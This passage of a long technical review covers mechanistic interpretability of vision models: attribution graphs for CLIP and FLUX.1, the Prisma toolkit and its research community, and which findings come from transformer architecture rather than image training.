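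The CLIP experiments used 100 words and three kinds of icon: pictures without the word, pictures of the written word, and mixtures. Each word had ten icons of each kind. Ding and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over all the patches, then worked backwards from the score for the correct word. They assigned that score one unit of credit and divided it among the features that raised the score, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a fire feature contributes 3 to the score for "angry" and a face feature contributes 1, the fire feature gets 0.75 and the face feature gets 0.25. They then divided each feature's credit among its own sources in the same way. The method drops negative edges, so it would miss inhibition of the kind found in FLUX.1.

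Features for colours and simple shapes received the most credit in every layer of CLIP, but the share of credit for objects, written words and abstract ideas grew with depth. For icons of written words, CLIP had a distinct route from simple shapes to text features. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions.

The names on these paths depend heavily on how Ding and colleagues assigned them. A language model listed what was visible in the icons for each abstract word. The researchers named each feature after the items that best matched its activations, then discarded any name for something absent from the icon being analyzed. Annotators judged 74.6% of the resulting pairs, such as fire and "angry", to be specifically related, compared with 22.9% when the researchers paired the names with the wrong abstract word. But the candidate names for "angry" all came from icons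 of "angry", so even randomly chosen features might have received related names. Naming random features using the same icons would have been a stricter control.

The intervention test doesn't depend on the names given to the features. When the researchers added strong noise to features on the paths with the most credit, which together held up to half of the total credit, the probability of the correct word fell about sevenfold. Noise on random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. The traced features therefore matter to CLIP's answer. To show that CLIP recognizes anger through fire, one would have to suppress only the fire features and check that the probability of "angry" falls more than that of unrelated words.

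### Can anyone read a circuit this dense?

Image models can have many more active features than language models, partly because they need more features per token and partly because an image has many tokens.

| Study | Model | Tokens per image | Active features per token in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer language model | – | about 100 in all layers together |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 48 |
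| Damianos and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 64 |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1 | 1,024 | 82–605 |
| Ding and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B-32 | 49 | 1,024 |

A ten-token text prompt activates about 1,000 features across all layers of the language model, counting each token separately. In a single layer, one image activates about 12,000 features in Yang and colleagues' transcoders for Gemma, 50,000 in CLIP, and 84,000 to 620,000 in FLUX.1.

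CLIP's SAEs were also dense, but 1,024 active features per patch is a special case because CLIP's vectors have only 768 dimensions. Any 768 independent directions can represent such a vector exactly, so a transcoder that may use 1,024 is under little pressure to find directions that correspond to single concepts. Dictionaries for image tokens don't always need to be this dense. In Gemma, Damianos and colleagues found that raising the limit from 64 active features to 128 or 256 did not improve reconstruction, although they averaged over text and image tokens.

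Researchers shrink the graphs by combining tokens. Mazur and colleagues sum each feature's contributions across positions, which together with pruning reduces a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to 310. A feature that contributes +5 in one place and −5 in another then appears to contribute nothing, so they also keep a map of where each feature fires. Ding and colleagues average activations before tracing, so their edges can't show which patch influenced which.

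Even the reduced FLUX.1 graphs have a median of about 16,000 edges. Pruned graphs for language models are of similar size, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, but each of those explains a word of output, while a FLUX.1 graph explains one intermediate feature. Researchers read only part of these graphs. Mazur and colleagues built about 150, inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each and kept the graphs that suggested a hypothesis they could test. Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate visual features, which they merged by hand. The small diagrams in these studies are therefore a person's summary of a few paths. They can suggest hypotheses to test by intervention, as in the stop sign example, but they don't describe everything the model did.

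### How much the graphs explain

In the FLUX.1 graphs, features account for 46% of the input to an image feature, after subtracting constant terms. Error nodes account for 30% and the original embeddings for 12%, and the rest is lost to cutoffs and pruning. Features account for 84% of the input to a text feature. However, most of the 512 text positions used in training were padding, which may make text MLPs look easier to copy than they are on real words.

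None of the language-model figures measures quite the same thing. The 20% that Ameisen and colleagues lost through pruning is relative to the full graph, which already contains error nodes. Replacing MLPs gives another rough comparison. With all its MLPs replaced, their language model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. With 32 of its MLPs replaced, FLUX.1 produced compressed images with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The overall composition stayed the same, but fine details changed.

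Transcoder results on FLUX.1 come closest to those on language models in a test of whether graphs predict the effects of interventions. Mazur and colleagues took the 30 most influential features in each graph, removed them one at a time from the original FLUX.1, and measured the change in the other 29. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for image features, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues obtained in a similar test on a language model. For text features the correlation was only 0.55, even though features explained 84% of the text features' input. A graph can therefore account for most of a feature's activation and still predict the effects of interventions less accurately.

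### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph computed with frozen attention shows what information a head copied from a patch, but not why the head attended to that patch. In the earlier example, a head gave the patch next to the cat's nose a weight of 0.25. Suppose the head attended to that patch because of the whiskers on it. According to the graph, halving the whisker activation from 4 to 2 should reduce the contribution from 1 to 0.5. If the weight also falls to 0.05, the contribution drops to 0.1, and the head copies less of everything else on that patch too.

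Freezing attention already causes problems in text models. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. They also kept attention fixed during their interventions, so those tests miss such effects too. Mazur and colleagues let attention respond when they removed features from FLUX.1, so their correlation of 0.68 reflects some of the error from freezing attention in the graph. But they removed each feature at only one position, which may be too small a change to redirect an attention head.

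An image generator has the same problem with colour. For "a red apple and a blue cup", it has to match each colour to the right object. Mazur and colleagues found weak contributions from text features for red in the graph for the cup's blue. When they amplified such features across 16 similar prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of images, and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. The graph can show that red reached the cup, but explaining why would require tracing how the heads computed their attention weights, which they leave to future work.

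## Building tools and a community: the Prisma project

To patch an activation or insert an SAE, researchers need software that can interrupt a model partway through its computation. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, engineers usually optimize machine-learning software for training models, not for studying the internals of trained ones. In 2022, Neel Nanda released TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers save, change, remove or replace activations while a model such as GPT-2 runs. Language-model researchers later gained SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features.

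Researchers had few interpretability tools for image models. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to the vision-language model BLIP and reported that existing tools were unusable on such models without considerable changes. Its own tool supported only causal tracing on BLIP. Prisma, by Sonia Joseph and collaborators, brought many methods to a wide range of vision transformers. Other groups now treat Prisma as standard software, although many of the main results on image models come from researchers who trained their own SAEs and transcoders.

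### From teaching code to a toolkit

Joseph is a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In *ViT Prisma*, Joseph (2023) provided simple code for training small vision transformers and offered $5 to $20 to anyone who found a conceptual error in it. According to a release note on Safety's *Vit-prisma* page, the developers saved a copy of the early code before restructuring the library to resemble TransformerLens. Joseph thought the simpler version might still be useful for teaching.

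In March 2024, Joseph announced the new version in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, written with Nanda. The project had grown out of Blake Richards's laboratory at Mila and out of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The library came with three tutorial notebooks and supported standard vision transformers, a video transformer and TinyCLIP, a small version of CLIP. Joseph argued that safety research has to cover images because advanced AI systems will handle them, though some commenters disputed this.

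The post's open problems ranged from easy exploratory projects to advanced investigations, and one group covered extending existing techniques to new architectures and datasets. Joseph called diffusion models the next obvious frontier, but expected them to require a larger conceptual leap because they remove noise over many steps. Researchers who later trained SAEs on image generators did have to deal with features that change during denoising.

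Prisma's developers also wrote in a planning document that they wanted to build a community whose members would share early, rough results on Discord and LessWrong. They would know the effort was working if it led to a cascade of related papers, blog posts and code. Their task list included larger versions of CLIP and labels for individual patches of ImageNet photographs.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues described a much larger library in *Prisma* in April 2025. It covered more than 75 image and video transformers and included more than 80 trained SAEs, as well as transcoders. It also provided toy vision transformers for people with little computing power.

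### Hooks, caches and inserted SAEs

Prisma's main component is HookedViT, a vision transformer that lets researchers attach functions, called hooks, to named points throughout the model, such as the residual stream after layer 5. When the computation reaches one of these points, the library passes the activation to the attached function, and the rest of the model continues with whatever the function returns.

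Most interpretability experiments need only a different function. A function that stores a copy of the activation and returns the original creates a cache. One that returns an activation saved from another photograph performs activation patching, and one that returns an attention head's average output performs mean ablation.

To insert an SAE, the function replaces the activation $\mathbf x$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$. The change in the model's loss then shows how much the missing information matters. (With some of Prisma's SAEs, the loss fell instead of rising.) To remove feature *j* as well, with activation $c_j$ and direction $\mathbf f_j$, the function can return either of two vectors:

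$$\hat{\mathbf x}-c_j\mathbf f_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf x-c_j\mathbf f_j$$

The first vector leaves out both the feature and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance, 20% is missing before the researcher removes any feature, so a fair test compares the result with a run on $\hat{\mathbf x}$ rather than with the original model. The second vector keeps what the SAE missed, so any change from the original model's output comes only from removing the feature.

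Cached activations take up a lot of space. In CLIP's ViT-B-32, one layer's residual stream has 50 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 38,400 numbers per image. Saving that layer for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A researcher who downloads a trained SAE doesn't have to store these activations or train the SAE.

### What carried over from language tools

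Prisma took its hooks, caching and patching directly from Nanda's TransformerLens library, along with the idea of supplying toy models. Its nine tiny vision transformers correspond to a one-layer language model in TransformerLens. Direct logit attribution, which splits a class score into contributions from individual layers or heads, also needed little change, because the layers of both language and vision transformers add their outputs to a residual stream. In Joseph's demonstration, a classifier began to distinguish a tabby cat and a collie from a banana at the eighth layer.

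Adapting the input and output took more work because image models have no vocabulary. Prisma's logit lens assigns each patch one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Joseph displayed these classes as emoji so that a person could see the whole grid at a glance. The limited set of classes can produce odd labels. One model labelled children as "abaya", a kind of robe, and Joseph suspected it was responding to their ethnicity.

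Attention maps also become harder to read. A language model's tokens form a line, but ViT-B-32 processes a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches as a list, so a patch and the one directly below it are seven places apart. Joseph built an interactive viewer that relates the 50-by-50 attention map to positions in the picture, and found first-layer heads with geometric patterns, including a "Corner Head" and an "Edges Head". Joseph considered these surprising because the list has no explicit rows or columns. However, each patch token already includes a position embedding, so a head could learn such a pattern without detecting anything in the image.

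### Two research communities

After spending the summer of 2024 at MATS, Joseph became a visiting researcher on video generation at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. In a post later that year, Joseph tried to explain the SAE and FAIR research communities to each other. Much of the SAE research had developed on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Most people at FAIR were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, though a few followed it closely. FAIR's researchers had long experience with images and video and their own approach to interpretability. This is one person's account of two institutions, but it fits the separate histories of the methods.

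Joseph thought vision and language researchers each had methods the other could use. Vision researchers often label a model's components with CLIP's text encoder, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for attention heads, and Joseph wanted to see this tried on language models. The method can also be used on an image model without a text encoder by adding an adapter, a small network that translates the model's vectors into CLIP's. Joseph trained a four-layer adapter from TinyCLIP to a larger CLIP model, then used a diffusion model to turn the translated vector of a photograph of a man back into an image, which was a rough likeness. Adapters take little compute to train, but the resulting labels inherit CLIP's biases, so a label for a DINOv2 feature may partly reflect what CLIP learned.

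Mechanistic interpretability could contribute causal tests. A feature that fires on pies may not affect whether a classifier recognizes a pie, and switching the feature off is a simple way to check. Such tests can also catch bad labels. In images of frogs that Joseph and collaborators had shown to GPT-4, a feature was active on the leaves, but GPT-4 kept describing the frogs. When they masked the frogs, GPT-4 often lacked the context to identify what remained.

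Joseph also worried that research on circuits and SAEs was rederiving older results from causal inference and disentanglement, the study of representations that separate the factors behind the data. But Joseph expected the conclusions to differ, because the older work had seldom aimed to control or audit a model.

The worry seems justified for the dictionaries themselves. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trace sparse dictionary learning to Olshausen and Field's 1997 work, and the older K-SVD method may reconstruct CLIP's vectors as well as an SAE does. The worry is less convincing for interventions such as suppressing a graffiti feature in a trained classifier, because they test whether a particular network uses what a dictionary finds.

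Joseph also complained in the post that claims about which layers are interpretable were often folklore. Joseph called for a benchmark of how well neurons and SAE features can steer a model. The following year, Joseph and colleagues ran much of that comparison on CLIP and found that similar shares of neurons and SAE features were steerable in deeper layers.

### From MIV to HOW

In June 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision workshop (MIV) took place at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The organizers wrote in their Manifund funding proposal, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, that they knew of no earlier workshop on the subject at a vision conference. They thought interpretability was a smaller field in vision than in language because language research has traditionally had closer ties to safety.

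Several organizers had done work that others in the field build on. Gandelsman had decomposed CLIP's output by attention head, Gandikota had developed the editing method UCE, and Materzyńska had assembled one of the datasets that Joseph and colleagues used to test defences against typographic attacks. Nanda offered a little money for extras such as dinners, reasoning that workshops help junior researchers meet senior ones and start collaborations.

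The first session on the MIV workshop (2025) programme was a 50-minute presentation of Prisma. CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) proceedings contain 11 papers, including Bozoukov's study of InceptionV1 and a paper by Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues on decoding vision transformers with a diffusion model.

The organizers broadened the workshop for 2026 and renamed it "How Do Vision Models Work?" (HOW). Its page, *How Do Vision Models Work*, describes a move from mechanistic analysis to a wider scientific study of vision models. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) added two topics: how models generalize beyond their training data and whether their circuits resemble those in the human brain.

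The proceedings of CVPR's 2026 workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?* also contain 11 papers, including Tartaglini and Lepori's study of attention heads that follow outlines. Only one title mentions SAEs, compared with two in 2025. The equal totals are weak evidence of whether the field is growing, because both workshops had a second track for work that does not appear in the proceedings.

### Who uses Prisma

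Prisma has been most useful to other groups for comparisons, because it saved them from building the methods they wanted to improve on. Żukowska and colleagues used it to adapt two gradient-based methods for finding circuits in language models, then used these as baselines for their own method. Qin and colleagues used Prisma's SAEs as a baseline for Sparse CLIP.

Researchers who needed an SAE for their main experiment often trained their own. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, required SAEs at every layer of three models. *From What to How* (2025) trained SAEs for several versions of CLIP. Each took three hours for ViT-B-32 and 16 hours for the larger ViT-L-14 on a Tesla V100, a GPU from 2017. A lab with one GPU can therefore easily train an SAE suited to its own question. Prisma's collection saves more time for someone who wants to compare many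 layers, since training 80 SAEs at three hours each would take ten days.

Liu and colleagues wanted to find which of CLIP's attention heads respond to written words, but an SAE trained on the residual stream combines the outputs of all the heads. So they built a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head, which ties every feature to one head, and a shared decoder that predicts the whole attention layer's output. They then looked for heads whose features depended on patches containing text and were active on images that otherwise had little in common. Shifting those heads' attention from the patches to the CLS token improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

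People still use Prisma in 2026, but there is less evidence of continuing development. *IRIS* (August 2026), a study of vision transformers, counts it among the field's standard infrastructure, alongside TransformerLens and NNsight, a general library for changing activations. In late 2024, Snyk's *vit-prisma* page recorded nine contributors and 179 GitHub stars, small numbers for an open-source project. In April 2025, Safety's *Vit-prisma* page still listed a version from March 2024 as the latest packaged release. Anyone who installed that package instead of the code on GitHub would have missed a year of work. Suresh, one of the core contributors, has since studied hallucinations and unusual inputs in transformers, including jailbreak prompts for language models, according to Mila's *Praneet Suresh* page.

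Other groups have built their own tools. Thomas Fel released Overcomplete, a library for training sparse dictionaries, while at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Much of the work on DINOv2's dictionary also took place there. *Interpreto* (2025) lists both Overcomplete and Prisma as options for training SAEs. Gorton and McGrath were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, when they and Michaud studied how SAEs tile a manifold.

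Models that answer questions about images also have their own libraries. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) introduces VLM-Lens, which supports probes but not circuit discovery. In *Spectra*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a mechanistic interpretability library for four model families, including LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

Image generators went without a comparable toolkit for longer. *DreamReader* set out to provide one in March 2026, two years after Joseph had called diffusion models the next frontier. Before *DreamReader*, researchers often used NNsight and wrote the diffusion-specific parts themselves. Several groups had already trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, FLUX and Stable Diffusion without a shared library, but the lack of one probably made their results harder to reproduce and compare.

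## Which findings came from the architecture and which from images

Researchers have applied similar interpretability methods to convolutional image models, vision transformers and language models. Comparing the results can help explain why a finding appears. If it appears in vision transformers and the convolutional model InceptionV1 but not in language models, the most likely cause is training on images. If it appears in vision transformers and language models but not in InceptionV1, the most likely cause is the transformer architecture.

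| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | InceptionV1, ResNet-50 | Little studied with these methods |
| Transformer | CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2 | GPT-2, CLIP's text encoder |

A finding that appears in all three well-studied groups probably has a more general cause than the architecture or images, or comes from the method used to look for it. A finding that appears only in vision transformers could come from the way they apply the transformer architecture to images, for instance by cutting a picture into patches.

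These inferences are weaker because the cell for text models without attention is nearly empty, and such models would help show which findings need a transformer. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses SAEs to compare Pythia-70m, a transformer, with Mamba-130m, which carries information along a text in a running state instead of using attention. But the Pythia SAE came from a public library and has 32,768 features, while the researchers trained their own for Mamba with 12,288. Any difference in the features could come from the SAEs or the model sizes.

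### Other differences between the models

Image models also differ in their training task. Ghiasi and colleagues found features in CLIP's vision transformer that match phrases in captions, such as a view "from above" or many copies of one object. They did not find these features in vision transformers trained only to classify images. Since both kinds of model are transformers trained on images, neither axis of the table explains the difference.

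Patch size also varies between models. One version of CLIP divides each picture into 49 patches, while DINOv2 uses 256, so each CLIP patch token covers about five times as much of the picture.

The interpretability method can matter more than either architecture or data. For *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained the same kinds of SAE on convolutional networks and transformers. They then took the direction that each model's classifier uses for each class and measured its similarity to the closest dictionary entry, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages for dictionaries of about 32,000 entries:

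| Model | Top-K SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Whether the scores group by architecture depends on the SAE. Both convolutional networks score higher than the transformer with the archetypal SAE, but with the Top-K SAE, ResNet-50 is much closer to the transformer than to ConvNeXt. In the test with collages of four objects, changing the SAE raised accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points, while ResNet-50 and three transformers differed from one another by less than two points under either SAE.

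### Comparing whole layers

The first detailed comparisons did not use SAEs. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared entire layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of *X* and *Y* are two layers' activations for the same images, the method computes

$$K=XX^{\top},\qquad L=YY^{\top},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

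*K* and *L* are tables, one for each layer, of how similar each pair of images is in that layer. HSIC centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and sums the products, up to a constant factor. CKA is therefore high when the same pairs of images are similar in both layers, even if the layers' neurons have nothing else in common.

Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, a dataset of 300 million images. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a vision transformer's layers, and the upper half resembled the next third of the transformer's. The transformer's last third did not closely resemble any ResNet layer. Raghu and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly work on the CLS token, which a ResNet doesn't have.

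A vision transformer's early and late layers also resembled each other much more than a ResNet's did. To find out why, the researchers trained transformers without the residual stream's skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little in common with those after it, which is good evidence that the residual stream causes the resemblance. ResNets have skip connections too, but the transformer's carried a larger share of each layer's output, so this is a difference of degree rather than a contrast between attention and convolution.

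In the transformer's first layers, some attention heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others to the whole picture. In the first block, the more local a head was, the more its outputs resembled those of early ResNet layers. The two larger transformers did not learn to attend locally in their early layers when trained on ImageNet alone, and they performed much worse. With enough data, a transformer can therefore learn the local processing that is built into a convolutional network.

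The amount of training data also affects how the two models' layers match. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) repeated the comparison on small datasets and found that the transformer could need more layers to reach representations like a ResNet's. A result about vision transformers may therefore hold only for those trained on large datasets.

Another apparent effect of architecture came largely from how the models use their last layer to classify an image. In that layer, each of a vision transformer's patch tokens still resembled its own part of the image, while each position in a ResNet resembled a broad area. A ResNet averages all its positions before classifying, whereas the transformer reads only the CLS token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer to average its tokens too, its last-layer tokens resembled their own parts of the image much less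 distinctly.

Ghiasi and colleagues disagreed that ordinary vision transformers stay localized through the last layer. When they kept the CLS token away from the patches until the last of 12 layers, the model still classified 78.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. They concluded that the last layer works as a learned form of the averaging in a convolutional network. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and tests.

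Ghiasi and colleagues found that the features in vision transformers progress from textures to parts to objects across layers, much like those in convolutional networks. The two kinds of model differed most clearly in which parts of a picture they could use. With the object masked, four vision transformers had a normalized top-5 accuracy of 28–34%, compared with 16–20% for four convolutional networks. With the background masked, the figures were 94–96% and 87–91%. Removing fine texture also hurt the performance of ResNets more than that of vision transformers.

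These results don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the researchers used pretrained models from several collections, and the models' training may have differed. The masked pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so a model might recognize a background because it had memorized the photograph.

### Finding concepts that two models share

CKA scores how similar two layers are but doesn't identify what they share. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare individual concepts instead. They cut images of one class into pieces, record a model's activations for each piece, and factor the activations into ten concepts. They then use sparse linear regression to predict the strength of each concept from a second model's activations. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths measures how well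 the second model represents the concept.

The first test of the method used a deliberately created difference between two networks. One ResNet-18 was trained on bird photographs in which a pink square usually marked the common eider, a species of duck. Another was trained on photographs in which the square appeared at random on every species, so it did not help identify any of them. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about 0), but they predicted two other concepts well.

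The researchers then compared a ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer of similar accuracy, both trained on ImageNet. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. A few had low similarity but mattered a lot to one model's decisions. For example, the ResNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The best prediction of this concept from the transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people.

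This is the closest existing study to a controlled comparison, and it favours the view that most concepts don't depend on the architecture. But it covers only each model's second-to-last layer, where learning the same 1,000 labels would push any two models towards similar concepts. The barbell concept is also weak evidence that convolution matters, because Kondapaneni and colleagues again found important concepts that one model represented poorly when they compared two ResNets or two vision transformers.

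Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for three models at once: DINOv2, an ImageNet classifier and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions as CLIP does. Each model *i* has its own encoder and its own set of directions $D^{(i)}$, but all three share a list of features. Training picks one model at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as feature strengths *Z*, and uses *Z* to reconstruct the activations of every model:

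$$Z=\mathrm{Encoder}^{(i)}(A^{(i)}),\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_{j}\left\|A^{(j)}-ZD^{(j)}\right\|$$

To see which features the models share, the researchers calculate what fraction $p_i$ of a feature's activations comes from each of the *M* models, then compute the entropy

$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

A feature that fires equally often in all three models scores 1. One that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, and one that fires in only one scores 0. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features scored near 1, another cluster scored about 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

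Features can be equally frequent in all three models even when the models detect different things. All three detected a feature on the same patch in only 27% to 34% of cases, depending on which model's activations one counts. The loss also rewards features that help reconstruct all three models' activations, so the results probably overstate how much the models share.

All three models are transformers, so this study can't show whether a convolutional network would have the same features. It provides more evidence about training, because some features fired only in DINOv2, including ones for converging lines, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these to DINOv2's training on different views of the same picture. This is reasonable, but DINOv2's training images also differed from those of the other models.

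### Straighter paths through a video

Training can also matter more than architecture for how a model represents change over time. If $\mathbf x_t$ is a model's activation vector for frame *t* of a video, the curvature at that frame is the angle between one step and the next:

$$\mathbf v_t=\mathbf x_t-\mathbf x_{t-1},\qquad c_t=\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf v_t\cdot\mathbf v_{t+1}}{\|\mathbf v_t\|\,\|\mathbf v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

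An activation path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0) has a curvature of 0 degrees, while one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) has a curvature of 90 degrees. Human perception follows straighter paths than the raw pixels do.

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured the curvature of the path that a video's frames trace through the representations of a range of image and video models. Ordinary ResNets and vision transformers both made the path more curved than it was in the pixels. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify images slightly altered to fool it, made the path straighter than in the pixels in both architectures. It had little effect on models that outline objects, whose output has to change with every frame.

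Harrington and colleagues conclude that straightness depends on training and task, not on architecture alone. The evidence is stronger for convolutional networks, because the adversarially trained transformer they tested had also learned to ignore rotation. That transformer was a CrossViT, which processes patches of two sizes in separate paths, and one of those paths straightened videos even in a CrossViT with ordinary training.

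### Massive activations

Some effects seem to come from the transformer architecture. In both language models and vision transformers, researchers have found massive activations, which are a few entries of the activation vector that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They tend to occur in the same entries for every input and may act as constants that the model adds to its computation.

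In some large vision transformers, a few patch tokens over plain background have much longer vectors than the others and seem to store information about the whole picture. DINOv2's registers are spare tokens for storing this information. This fits the finding that hundreds of DINOv2's features fire only on registers and respond to properties such as lighting or motion blur.

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations in five diffusion transformers, including versions of FLUX. In each layer, they ranked the entries of the activation vector by average size and set the largest to zero throughout denoising. Image quality collapsed, while zeroing the same number of the smallest entries did little damage. But the largest entries contain most of the vector's total magnitude, so we would expect removing them to do more harm. Removing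 an equal amount of magnitude from ordinary entries would be a fairer control.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They sorted the image tokens in FLUX.2-klein into two groups using only the 12 largest entries, then compared one group with an outline of the picture's main subject. The overlap, as a share of the total area, reached about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the 12 smallest entries and a value in between for 12 random ones. Copying the largest entries from one prompt's run into another's also moved the image towards the first prompt. The largest entries therefore carry information about the picture's content, although earlier work had found that they mainly affect fine detail.

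A plausible cause of massive activations is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its attention somewhere harmless. Convolution has no such constraint. But Turri and colleagues note that massive activations in diffusion transformers are tied to layers that rescale each activation according to the denoising step or other conditions. Ordinary vision transformers and language models don't have these layers, so similar outliers may have different causes. Searching for massive activations in convolutional networks would help test the attention explanation, since researchers have mostly assumed they are absent there.

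### Verdicts on individual findings

| Finding | Where researchers found it | Likely source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | InceptionV1, three vision transformers | Images | Strong |
| Circuits that build curves from lines | The same four models | Images | Weak: one traced example per transformer |
| Branch specialization | InceptionV1 | Parallel branches | Strong that it occurs, weak on why |
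| Position detectors | Vision transformers, language models | Position embeddings | Moderate |
| Features aligned with the patch grid | A vision transformer | Cutting images into patches | Weak: one clear example |
| Polysemantic neurons | All three groups | Neither | Strong |
| Hundreds of active features per patch | Some SAEs for CLIP | Not images alone | Strong against images alone, weak on the cause |
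| Knowledge site in the first attention layer | CLIP's text encoder | Not architecture alone | Moderate |
| Massive activations | Vision, diffusion and language transformers | Transformers | Moderate: no convolutional comparison |

The evidence on curve detectors shows only that a network trained on photographs can learn them without convolution. Language models can't serve as a comparison because they have no curves to detect. InceptionV1's curve neurons have gaps between them that the transformers' SAE features don't have. These gaps probably come from the method of analysis, because SAEs filled several of them in InceptionV1 too.

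Branch specialization may not depend on convolution. A transformer's attention heads also work in parallel, and some heads in CLIP specialize in colours, shapes or places. If the feedback loop that Voss and colleagues proposed for InceptionV1 also operates in attention heads, specialization is caused by parallel structure, which both convolutional networks and transformers can have.

Position detectors in vision transformers probably come from the position embeddings in the input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches in the same row or column have similar learned position embeddings, which would make row and column detectors easy to form. InceptionV1 has no position embeddings, but it could detect the edges of an image from the blank padding around them. The search Kim and colleagues ran on vision transformers might therefore find some position features in InceptionV1 too.

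It is still unclear how common polysemantic neurons are. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes single units in both convolutional networks and transformers as often polysemantic. Kim and colleagues describe vision transformers as the more polysemantic of the two. If they are right, the architecture affects how much features share neurons, even though it doesn't cause the sharing.

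### Two cases where the table misleads

SAEs for CLIP had 300 to 700 active features per patch, far more than SAEs for GPT-2 had per token. Images alone can't explain this difference, although the table suggests they do because both models are transformers. The SAE for DINOv2, another transformer trained on images, explained more than 88% of the variance with eight active features per token.

The contrast with DINOv2 doesn't identify the cause either. The two SAEs limited the number of active features in different ways and covered different layers, and the models had different patch sizes and objectives. Thasarathan and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training the same kind of SAE on the last layer of each model. Separate SAEs explained about 80% of the variance in DINOv2 and 70% in both SigLIP and the ImageNet classifier. DINOv2 seems easier to describe sparsely, but this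 gap is small compared with the 40- to 90-fold difference in active features in the first comparison, much of which probably comes from differences between the SAEs.

Causal tracing found knowledge in the first self-attention layer of CLIP's text encoder, but in the middle MLPs of GPT. Both models are transformers that read text from left to right, so according to the table, the locations should be similar. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine where causal tracing finds knowledge.

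The two experiments also gave the models different tasks. GPT has to supply a fact missing from its prompt, such as the city where a landmark stands. The prompt for Stable Diffusion already contains "Van Gogh", so the text encoder only has to combine the parts of the name and pass the result on. An early attention layer is a natural place to do that. Tracing GPT on a task that only requires it to combine the parts of a name would show whether the difference comes from the model or the task.

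### The missing experiment

No study has yet applied one feature-finding method, layer by layer, to a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same images with the same objective. Kondapaneni and colleagues come closest, but they compared only late layers and did not trace circuits.

OpenAI's original CLIP models would suit a first comparison, because some have a convolutional image encoder and others a vision transformer, but all learned to match the same 400 million images with their captions. Researchers could train the same type of SAE on both, choose SAEs that explain the same share of the variance in activations, and compare the number of active features, the curve detectors and the position detectors. The comparison would be imperfect because the convolutional encoders end with an attention layer, but this should matter little for early features such as curves.

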